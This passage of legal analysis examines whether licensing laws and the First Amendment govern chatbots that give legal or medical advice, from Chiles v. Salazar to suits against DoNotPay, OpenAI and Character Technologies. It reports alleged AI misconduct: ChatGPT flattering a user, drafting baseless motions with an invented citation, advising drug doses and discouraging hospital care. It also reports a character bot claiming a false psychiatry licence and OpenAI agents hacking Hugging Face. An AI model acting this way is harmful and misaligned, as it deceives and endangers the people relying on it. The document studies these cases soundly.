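This conflicts with the reading of Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez, who wrote separately in Hines's case. She compared two of his emails. One advised an owner about the wrap on a particular pigeon's injured wing, and Texas counted this as practising veterinary medicine. The other gave the owner of an itchy dog several possible causes and general recommendations on flea and tick products, and Texas did not object. Officials could tell the two apart only by reading them, so Ramirez concluded that a rule against individualized advice is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny.

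If Ramirez is right, the distinction that judges have used to protect publishers since Norman Dacey's case is a constitutional problem. The Second Circuit's view is easier to reconcile with the older cases, since New York's restriction applies whether a volunteer tells a debtor to fight or to pay. But Ramirez is right that an official cannot identify a forbidden conversation without knowing what the volunteer said.

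Upsolve asked the Supreme Court to review the 2025 decision. Meanwhile, its case went back to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which dismissed it on 6 March 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, 2026). Upsolve's lawyers sent the justices the new opinion in a *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (McNamara and Sanz, 2026), but on 30 March the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

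Upsolve has appealed to the Second Circuit again, in case number 26-847. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, supported the appeal in June in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal* (Berry and Greenberg, 2026). A judge who grants a motion to dismiss rules on the complaint alone, before either side presents evidence. The central issue in the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which also supports Upsolve, is therefore whether New York must show that such advice harms anyone.

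Whether a state must produce evidence of harm may matter more than the dispute over content. Texas and Indiana lost under intermediate scrutiny, the test the Second Circuit chose for New York, because they had no such evidence. New York has so far won without having to produce that evidence.

### Chiles v. Salazar

On 31 March 2026, the day after it declined to hear Upsolve's case, the Supreme Court ruled for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 Colorado law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, with possible penalties of a fine, probation or loss of the licence. It expressly let them support a young person's identity exploration or gender transition. Some of Chiles's clients wanted to reduce same-sex attraction, and she wanted to help them. The lower courts regarded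 the ban as a rule about treatment that affected speech incidentally, so they applied rational-basis review and refused to block it.

Eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for them that Chiles only speaks, and that a state cannot turn her speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. Colorado let her express one view on a client's sexuality but forbade the opposite view. As applied to her, the law therefore discriminated by viewpoint, which governments may almost never do. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

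Gorsuch also took a narrow view of which rules affect speech only incidentally. A state may restrict speech closely tied to a separate illegal act, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. A rule against unlicensed diet advice fits neither description comfortably. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in *Del Castillo* therefore looks doubtful now, although *Chiles* did not mention the case.

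The ruling offers less guidance on who may give advice. Colorado's lawyer had conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully tell young clients what Chiles could not. An unauthorized-practice law does the reverse by letting licensed people advise and barring everyone else.

Colorado had defended its ban as an ordinary licensing law. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications a person needs to enter a profession, and that a state's interest in those qualifications does not automatically give it a right to dictate a professional's point of view. States can use this passage to argue that requiring qualifications of everyone who gives individualized advice belongs to the kind of long tradition that *NIFLA* left open, though Gorsuch did not rule that a state may do so.

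This argument would be stronger for doctors than for counsellors. Medical licensing in America began as early as 1639, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent, while Gorsuch noted that no state appears to have adopted a counsellor-licensing bill before 1976. But many states abolished medical licensing in the mid-1800s, which leaves a gap in that history. New Hampshire and Indiana laws from those decades show a similar gap in legal licensing.

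Colorado also compared its ban to malpractice law, under which courts have long made professionals pay for bad advice. Gorsuch pointed out that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, a requirement that can leave enough room for free speech. Colorado could punish Chiles without proving any injury. Her clients also could not consent to the therapy, whereas malpractice law sometimes lets patients agree to an unorthodox treatment. New York prosecutors don't have to prove injury to convict someone of unauthorized practice either, so a defendant there could use Gorsuch's comparison against them.

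Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately that a law regulating a subject without taking sides on it would raise "a different and more difficult question". Medical care usually involves speech, so rules about care often refer to what people say. If a rule poses no real danger that the state is suppressing ideas, strict scrutiny may not be needed. Kagan was writing about doctors and counsellors, but her reasoning fits a rule against unlicensed legal advice at least as well, because that rule applies whatever the adviser recommends.

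Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that Colorado had banned a harmful treatment and had restricted Chiles's speech only incidentally, because she delivered that treatment in words. Jackson limited her argument to health professionals who speak to patients, within the profession's expertise, to provide care. Professionals may argue about treatments in papers and speeches, she wrote, but they owe their patients competent care, and patients can seldom judge competing theories.

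Jackson also doubted that the neutral laws Kagan described exist in medicine. She argued that a state favors one viewpoint when it forbids a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, or when it enforces any standard of care. Gorsuch replied that professional opinion can be badly wrong. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and on Jackson's approach a state could then have banned counsellors from affirming their gay clients. Jackson answered that legislatures can change the law when the evidence changes.

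Gorsuch's example shows the danger of letting a state enforce whatever most professionals currently believe. But he does not explain how a licensing board could stop Jackson's dietitian before a patient is hurt. Malpractice suits, which he contrasted with Colorado's law, are available only after the harm. Jackson warned that even malpractice liability for speech might now be open to challenge, although Gorsuch's favourable description of it suggests otherwise.

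### What a state can still require

A state's power to regulate a person who gives individualized advice only in words now depends partly on where that person works. In New York and Florida, appeals court rulings still favour a state that requires a licence, although *Chiles* has weakened the Florida ruling and New York's rule is under appeal. North Carolina benefits from the Fourth Circuit's lenient approach to licensing laws. In Texas and Indiana, a person who only talks or writes can demand that the state produce evidence that this kind of advice causes real harm and that the rule prevents it.

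Suppose a volunteer without a licence helps the tenant facing eviction by counting the days in the landlord's notice and saying which box to tick. New York would treat this as a crime. Texas could also prosecute, but the volunteer could argue from Hines's case that the state was punishing only the communication of a message. Texas might reply that Hines was a licensed vet with four decades of experience, and that its courts have long held that choosing and completing legal forms takes a lawyer's skill. Willett's opinion does not settle which side would win.

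Evidence of specific mistakes would help the state more than general warnings about incompetence. A bar association would have a much stronger case than the Texas veterinary board had if it could show that volunteers miscounted notice periods and tenants lost their homes as a result.

A state's licensing rules are more likely to survive a free speech challenge if they leave people free to give advice. The state can punish fraud, such as lying to a client about holding a licence in order to be paid. It can require paid advisers to disclose plain facts, such as having no licence. It can let clients sue professionals whose careless advice injures them. It can also reserve physical work, such as surgery or preparing a body for burial, for licensed people, even if they talk while doing it.

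*Chiles* adds a limit on what the state may demand of people who already hold a licence. The state can test applicants' knowledge before it admits them, but it can almost never let licence holders give one answer to a contested question and forbid the opposite answer. Kagan and Sotomayor left open how courts should treat a rule that takes no side, and the other six justices in the majority did not address the question. The speakers in all these cases were human, and whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech is a separate dispute.

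## Lawsuits over chatbot advice, 2023 to 2026

DoNotPay attracted early licensing claims over AI advice because it called its product a lawyer. Joshua Browder started the company in 2015 to help drivers contest traffic tickets. By 2023 subscribers were paying $36 for two months of "The World's First Robot Lawyer", which offered prenuptial agreements, court filings and a script to read aloud in small claims court. DoNotPay had no licence to practise law and employed no lawyers. Browder also planned to have the program tell someone what to say during a court hearing, but postponed the plan because of "threats from State Bar prosecutors".

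### The robot lawyer

Jonathan Faridian, who had used DoNotPay to write several legal documents, brought a class action in San Francisco. His complaint, *Faridian v. DoNotPay*, relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets customers sue over business practices that another law forbids, in this case the law against unauthorized practice. DoNotPay asked the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration. In June 2023 it changed its slogan to "Your AI Consumer Champion", according to the ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*. A year later the two sides agreed to settle, leaving open whether the program had practised law. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' DoNotPay reaches settlement* reported that no terms were available.

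MillerKing, a Chicago firm of six lawyers, sued DoNotPay in March 2023 on behalf of every law firm in the United States. It alleged false advertising, as well as unauthorized practice under both of Illinois's statutes, the older one for unlicensed persons and the 1917 one for corporations. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel dismissed the case that November in *MillerKing LLC v. DoNotPay Inc* (2023) because the firm lacked standing, which in federal court requires a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. MillerKing had not named any client who had left it for DoNotPay, considered leaving, or heard of the company. It also had not shown that people who used DoNotPay for parking tickets would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

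MillerKing argued that it competed directly with DoNotPay and asked Rosenstengel to presume that it had lost business. She refused, reasoning that the firm's lawyers appear before judges and sign documents, while DoNotPay sold automated services online. DoNotPay had argued that it could not represent clients in court, advise them or review their documents, although its advertising, according to the complaint, promised the "best advice".

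Eleven days later, in another order in *MillerKing, LLC v. DoNotPay, Inc* (2023), Rosenstengel confirmed that a dismissal for lack of standing is never a final ruling on the merits, so other plaintiffs could still bring the same claims. But her reasoning makes it hard for lawyers to enforce licensing rules in federal court against software that mostly serves people who would not have hired them. State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rule, and a prosecutor or bar regulator does not need to have lost a client to bring a case.

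The FTC enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, so it did not need to prove the unauthorized practice of law. In September 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay's employees had never tested the quality or accuracy of its legal documents and advice. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), DoNotPay also claimed that it could find legal violations on a business's website using only the business's email address. DoNotPay's own site displayed praise that it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for a blog that the newspaper hosted.

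DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order, which the FTC made final in January 2025, also forbids the company from claiming without evidence that it can substitute for a professional service.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted for the complaint. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that his vote did not endorse the State Bar of California's claim that DoNotPay had practised law without a licence, because the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that "aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if directed at a company that built a system capable of accurate legal advice, or that honestly advertised a weaker one. The order is consistent with this view,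 since DoNotPay may keep selling legal help if it can support its claims about that help.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On 4 March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life, a US subsidiary of a Japanese company, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over legal advice from ChatGPT (Nippon Life, 2026). Nippon Life was not an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI had not advertised ChatGPT as a lawyer. The insurer had covered the employer of Graciela Dela Torre, and in 2019 it approved her disability claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021, after deciding that she was no longer disabled, and she sued. They settled on 2 January 2024. Dela Torre took a payment and gave up all claims connected with her policy, and the judge closed the case permanently.

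A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement had overlooked important facts. He replied that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers. According to Nippon, ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that her lawyers had pressured her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, writing that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

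Dela Torre filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. The day before the ruling, she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in the second case, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. After Nippon's in-house lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, asked for more time because of an injury, she demanded his medical records. She later accused him of forgery. Wax Jacobs is one of the lawyers named on the complaint against OpenAI.

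One filing cited a 2013 federal decision called Carr v. Gateway, which does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, it returned a summary and the same citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real arbitration case of that name in 2011, which ChatGPT may have garbled. Nippon cites the matching citation, along with symbols and phrasing that ChatGPT's answers share with the filings, as evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings. Dela Torre has also told a court that she regards ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers.

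Nippon accused OpenAI of interfering with a contract by helping Dela Torre to break the settlement, of aiding her abuse of the court process, and of practising law without a licence. It asked for $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asked for a declaration that OpenAI had broken Illinois law, and for orders barring the company from practising law in the state and from giving legal help to Dela Torre.

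Unlike the claims of interference with a contract and abuse of process, the licensing claim does not depend on Dela Torre having done something wrong, because unauthorized practice is the same offence whether the advice is good or bad. If a tenant used ChatGPT to find a valid defence to an eviction, the landlord could claim, as Nippon does, that OpenAI had practised law.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not have or use any "legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in each of her cases could decide whether her arguments were proper.

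Kalish objects that OpenAI is being inconsistent, because the same filing praises ChatGPT for helping people without lawyers. The criticism is fair with respect to "legal knowledge or skill". Nippon points out that ChatGPT has passed the bar examination, and many users ask it for help they would otherwise seek from a lawyer. But OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a system that predicts words follows a paragraph of Nippon's own complaint almost word for word, and the companies disagree about the legal consequences of that shared description.

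OpenAI's description of the technology is more useful against the contract claim, which requires intent to cause the breach, than against the claim of practising law without a licence. Illinois's definition of practising law does not mention intention or knowledge. It covers preparing court papers and "all advice to clients", so OpenAI's better arguments against the second claim are that Dela Torre was never its client and that she was representing herself.

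Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed its intention, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon also cited legal scholars who think that the persistence and adaptability of AI agents resemble what the law treats as intent. OpenAI answered that intent would require the AI to have desired the result. Nippon then quoted OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had called those agents "hyperfocused" on their goal.

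Nippon is right that a company cannot avoid a lawsuit just because its product is not a person, but manufacturers' liability for their tools does not show that OpenAI practised law. A scalpel maker may have to pay if the blade snaps, but it has not performed the operation. The monitoring argument is also weak, because the complaint does not identify any employee who read Dela Torre's chats. The behaviour of agents in a hacking incident is little evidence of whether ChatGPT intended anything when it drafted motions in 2025.

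Nippon sued OpenAI only under the older Illinois statute, which begins "No person shall be permitted to practice as an attorney" without a licence. It did not use the 1917 statute, which covers companies, although MillerKing had used both against DoNotPay three years earlier. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. The older statute could still cover OpenAI, because Illinois's general rules for reading statutes allow "person" to include a corporation, and the definition of legal practice that Nippon quotes comes from a 1933 case against a taxpayers' association. But OpenAI can argue that the legislature would not have needed the 1917 law if the older one already covered companies. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish wrote about it.

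### Medical advice

The plaintiffs in the medical cases against OpenAI are users who say that ChatGPT's advice injured them, or the parents of users who died. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an overdose in 2025. According to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*, his parents allege that on 31 May that year ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a plant-based supplement. In their complaint, filed on 12 May 2026, they say that it suggested drugs to suit the experience he wanted and offered to make playlists for it. They also allege that by recommending doses ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

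Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued in San Francisco that July. He says ChatGPT drew on his religious faith to talk him out of going to hospital, weeks before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. Meetali Jain, one of his lawyers, called ChatGPT a wedge between users and the people around them, according to Quartz (2026). Winters lost his job because of the illness. He wants damages and a suspension of ChatGPT Health, which encourages users to upload their medical records. FindLaw reports that the lawsuit cites research in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies. OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

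Two more suits followed in the autumn. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state with a history of depression and symptoms of bipolar disorder, also sued in San Francisco. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan described his complaint in *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026). Rosenthal says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses, and reassured him when he decided to depart from his doctor's instructions. In 2025 he spent several weeks in psychiatric care, at first voluntarily and then involuntarily. He says ChatGPT kept advising him after he left hospital, when it should have referred him to his doctor.

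In late October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's dose of the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These accounts all come from the plaintiffs, whose complaints may leave out warnings that appear in the full chat records. But the advice the complaints describe is much less like publishing than a newsletter is. A schedule for taking a particular patient off a drug is individualized advice in the ordinary sense, and a person who wrote one for pay without a licence would be practising medicine in almost any state.

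An injured patient can sue for careless advice without a licensing law, and a licensing violation may help the case less than it seems. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that she had to prove the treatment was careless, because a missing licence does not show that a practitioner lacked skill. The state's legislature later changed that rule, but the reasoning fits a chatbot, because a jury can decide whether the epilepsy schedule was dangerous without deciding whether software can practise medicine.

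### Does the statute reach software?

Courts had already held software companies responsible for the unauthorized practice of law, as the Ninth Circuit did with Frankfort Digital Services over its bankruptcy program. In those cases programmers had written the legal rules into the software, whereas no OpenAI employee wrote a template for reopening a disability settlement or a rule for reducing an epilepsy drug. This makes Judge Laughrey's comparison between LegalZoom's programmer and a lawyer with a client harder to apply to a general-purpose model.

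But OpenAI keeps more control over its product than the publisher of a program on a disc does, because it produces every answer on its own computers and can train the model to refuse certain requests. Nippon emphasizes that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and argues that it could have done so earlier. However, a term of use is a promise by the user and does not by itself stop the model from answering. If the model still drafts users' motions, a judge may give the term as little weight as the Maryland judge gave Upsolve's disclaimers.

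OpenAI's terms may matter more in a dispute about free speech. In *Vartuli*, the Second Circuit denied protection to trading signals because the seller had told customers to follow them without thinking. OpenAI tells users not to treat its chatbot's answers that way, although a frightened patient may not remember this.

### Who was hurt, and who may sue

| Suit | Who sued | Harm alleged | How far it got |
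|---|---|---|---|
| *Faridian v. DoNotPay* | A customer | Substandard legal documents | Settlement agreed in June 2024 |
| *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* | A law firm | Lost clients and goodwill | Dismissed in November 2023 for lack of standing |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | The user's opponent in court | $300,000 in legal costs | Pending in October 2026 |
| California medical suits | Users, or parents of users who died | Death, serious illness or psychiatric crisis | Filed in 2026 |

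Nippon can show a loss that MillerKing could not, because it paid lawyers to answer Dela Torre's filings. The users and parents in the medical suits have an even clearer injury. But an injury does not give someone a right to enforce a licensing law. Illinois's statute treats unauthorized practice as contempt of court, and the civil penalty MillerKing sought would have gone to a foundation, not to the firm. The Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Nippon's judge, ruled in Zillow's case that private people could not enforce Illinois's licensing law for property appraisers. OpenAI can argue that the same rule should apply to the licensing law for lawyers.

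Nippon's position is also unusual because licensing laws exist mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, and Dela Torre, who received it, is not complaining. The order Nippon wants would take a tool away from her at her opponent's request, even though she is not a party to the case.

California's unfair competition law makes it easier for a private plaintiff to rely on a licensing rule, but only if the plaintiff lost money or property because of the business's practice. Faridian had paid for a subscription, but a user of the free version of ChatGPT would have to show some other financial loss. Under this law, a court can order a business to stop and to return money, but not to pay compensation for an injury, so grieving parents have more to gain from their claims for negligence and defective design. A bill in New York would go further and let users sue over chatbot advice that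 only a licensed person could lawfully give.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The best-known ruling on this question, Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), did not involve licensing. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been talking with one of the characters for months. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive.

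Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that she had rejected the company's argument, but she had only declined to accept it before hearing evidence. She also allowed product claims over defects in the app's design, which she distinguished from the ideas the app conveyed. Judge Sneed had drawn a similar distinction between a book and its contents in the mushroom case. The two sides in Conway's case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

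The argument for protecting chatbot advice rests on the user's right to receive information, so it does not depend on whether a chatbot has rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without first asking whether the foreign sender had constitutional rights. A tenant who asks a chatbot what a lease means wants the answer for the same reasons people read Norman Dacey's book. A state that bans the answer because it is about law interferes with what the tenant may learn.

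The argument against protection is that nobody chose the message. A newspaper editor decides to print a column, but OpenAI's staff did not know what ChatGPT would tell Dela Torre. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in 2024 about social media companies that let AI decide which posts to remove. But the argument may go too far, since companies do choose the training and the general rules that shape a model's answers.

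In a licensing case, the way each side describes a chatbot's output can weaken its position on free speech. If OpenAI says that ChatGPT only predicts words and that its output reflects no legal knowledge, the company will find it harder to defend that output as its own expression. If Nippon says that the output is OpenAI's legal advice, it implies that a state punishing OpenAI for the advice is punishing communication. After *Hines* and *Chiles*, courts could then subject the licensing rule to demanding review.

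If judges do treat the output as speech, the injury claims are in a stronger position than the licensing claims, because Justice Gorsuch contrasted Colorado's ban with malpractice law in *Chiles*. Parents who sue for negligence have to prove that carelessness caused the death, while a claim that OpenAI practised medicine simply by answering requires no such proof.

### Does federal law protect the company?

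Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. But a company counts as a provider itself if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

Section 230 protection is hard to claim for ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI's computers generate them, whereas a social media site displays posts that its members have written. In a 2023 argument before the Supreme Court, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that composes something new goes beyond selecting other people's content and would fall outside the law. OpenAI could still argue that a model's answer repeats material from its training or that the user's prompt supplied it. This might work when a chatbot reproduces a passage from a web page, but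 not when it calculates a new dose for a particular patient.

Recent rulings on social media do little to help AI companies. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok, which had relied on Section 230 to resist claims over their products, according to Mealey's Litigation Report's *9th Circuit Tosses Appeals Of Orders Partly Denying Dismissal* (2026). Those companies could at least argue that their users had written the posts, an argument that is harder to make about text a chatbot generates.

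### Suing over the promises instead

State governments can avoid most of these difficulties by suing under consumer protection law. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, alleging that OpenAI pursued profit despite knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous. The state also wants a judge to declare the marketing of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October 2026. Pennsylvania has instead invoked licensing law against Character Technologies.

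A consumer protection case does not depend on whether software is a "person" or whether an answer is "practice". The attorney general has express authority to sue, so the state does not have to show that it lost money. Free speech is also a weaker defence, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The consumer protection case against DoNotPay ended within months in a payment and a binding order, while the licensing claims against the company led to a dismissal and a private settlement.

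But a deception claim depends on what a company has promised. DoNotPay was easy to accuse of deception because it had advertised a robot lawyer it had not tested. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is no substitute for a professional, so a state would have to find deception elsewhere, such as in general assurances that the product is safe. Even if a company described its chatbot's limits honestly, the chatbot could still give a patient a fatal schedule for coming off a drug.

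## Who practises when one person writes the instructions and a machine gives the advice

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies over a chatbot called Emilie. Members of the company's platform, Character.AI, have created more than eighteen million characters for other people to talk to. One member had described Emilie as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The board sued only the company, although the member had also influenced what Emilie told people.

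### Emilie's licence number

According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a chatbot called Emilie from many results. He said he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a medical education at Imperial College London and seven years in practice. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there and gave a false licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

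The board relied on the state's Medical Practice Act, under which no "person" may practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a licence. A judge can order an offender to stop without proof that anyone was injured. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, think this is the first time a medical board has used such an act in court against a chatbot. They explain that the Act forbids both practising medicine and claiming to be entitled to practise it, and that the board's case concerns the second. The board does not argue that Emilie's remarks about depression were medically wrong.

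The only text by Emilie's creator in the petition's factual allegations is the character's seven-word description. The board does not allege that this member wrote anything about Pennsylvania, Imperial College or a licence. The model probably invented these details to stay in character when the investigator asked for them. If so, the member chose the profession, the investigator raised the subject of a licence, and the company's model gave the false answer.

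The board's wording reflects this difficulty. The board says the company practised medicine "by allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, and the law firm Cooley (2026) likewise says the company "permitted" the claim. These words usually describe someone who lets another person break a rule, but the chatbot is not a person and the board has not accused the member. A simpler theory is that the company made the claim itself, through software it runs. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way about Frankfort Digital Services and its bankruptcy program.

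Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues in part that nobody can reasonably rely on an exchange after learning that it is fictional. This argument would be more useful against an injured patient's claim for damages than under the Act, which does not require anyone to have relied on the false statement.

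The argument from fiction is stronger as a claim that Emilie never really posed as a doctor. An actor who plays a surgeon does not break a title restriction, and "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction. But the investigator asked a factual question about a real state, and a depressed person who searches for "psychiatry" may not be looking for fiction. A judge would have to decide whether the disclaimer is enough to keep such a user from taking the answer literally.

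The National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) reports that the state wants to stop the company from offering characters "that purport to be health care professionals". A ban on false licence numbers would be easy to defend, since the First Amendment gives little protection to a commercial service that lies about its credentials. Banning every character who is a doctor would be harder to defend, because it would also cover characters in a hospital drama.

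Other companies' chatbots do the same. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, described a test by the news organization Spotlight PA in which characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Where a site had no suitable doctor character, the reporter wrote a description of one. In those conversations the reporter both wrote the instructions and received the answers, so the company running the model was the only other party that could have been practising medicine.

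Amir and colleagues expect few more cases like Emilie's, because companies have good reason to stop their models from claiming licences. They think the harder cases involve a chatbot that claims no licence but still provides something very like therapy. With human therapists, an appointment, a fee or a clinic helps show that treatment is taking place, but a chatbot's users see the same screen whether they want homework help or are in a mental health crisis.

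### The bankruptcy

In May, Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* noted that no court had ruled on the state's allegations. The Commonwealth Court had still issued no reported ruling when Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. Chapter 11 lets a business reorganize or sell itself under a judge's supervision.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, but Gatti (2024) explains that there is an exception for governments enforcing their "police and regulatory power". Courts generally let a case continue if it serves public policy, and halt it if the government is mainly trying to collect money. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual*, one test courts use favours actions to prevent future violations of the law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that Pennsylvania asked for an injunction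 and a cease-and-desist order, without damages, so its case probably falls within the exception. *Stay Doesn't Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (Kotler and Heaton, 2026) discusses a 2025 case in which a federal court in western Pennsylvania considered the same exception. If a private plaintiff had brought a licensing claim against the company, the bankruptcy would have halted it.

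The sale of the company is a bigger obstacle. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The bankruptcy judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it at the end of the month. After that, an injunction against Character Technologies would do little, because another company will run the characters.

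Smirks and Pangs signed its first contract, offering $10 million, on 16 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the contract requires a court order finding that the buyer is not liable for users' interactions with the platform before the sale. If the final order includes this finding, Pennsylvania probably cannot hold the buyer responsible for what Emilie told the investigator. The state should still be able to sue the buyer if a character claims a licence after the sale, since that would be the buyer's own conduct. Unless the state adds the buyer to the case, it may end without a ruling on who was practising medicine.

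### Instructions in use

Emilie's description is a very short instruction. Other people and companies write longer ones, and the writers differ in how much control they keep afterwards.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app. In one version from late 2025, it instructed the model to respond to questions such as whether to make a trade by providing facts, avoiding confident recommendations, and reminding people that "Claude is not a lawyer or financial advisor". Whoever writes a system prompt like this can change it at any time and usually works for the company that holds the conversations.

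OpenAI has let ChatGPT subscribers build custom assistants, called GPTs, since November 2023. The builder names and describes the assistant, writes its instructions, and can offer it to the public. OpenAI runs the assistant and stores the chats. The builder can edit or withdraw it but cannot read users' conversations. Builders who put an assistant on their own website, like the named person behind "Tenant Lawyer", can often read those conversations.

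Writers have the least control over instructions they share as files, because they cannot recall or correct copies that others have made. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced "skills", which are folders containing a plain-text file of directions that the model loads when a task calls for them. A few months later it published a set for companies' legal departments. One file directs the model to sort incoming confidentiality agreements into green, yellow and red, ranging from routine approval to full legal review. In an accompanying notice, Anthropic tells users to have a lawyer check the results, but the sorting still involves some legal judgment because it affects which agreements a lawyer reads closely.

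### What the developers' terms require

AI developers' contracts put much of the responsibility for licensed advice on the people who build with their models. OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 prohibit using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The previous version required businesses that built products with OpenAI's models to have a qualified professional review the advice and to tell users about the AI. The 2025 version applies to everyone who uses OpenAI's services.

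Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classifies legal, medical, insurance and financial guidance, among other things, as high-risk when a product serves consumers. The deployer must disclose that it uses AI, and "a qualified professional in that field must review the content" before it reaches the consumer.

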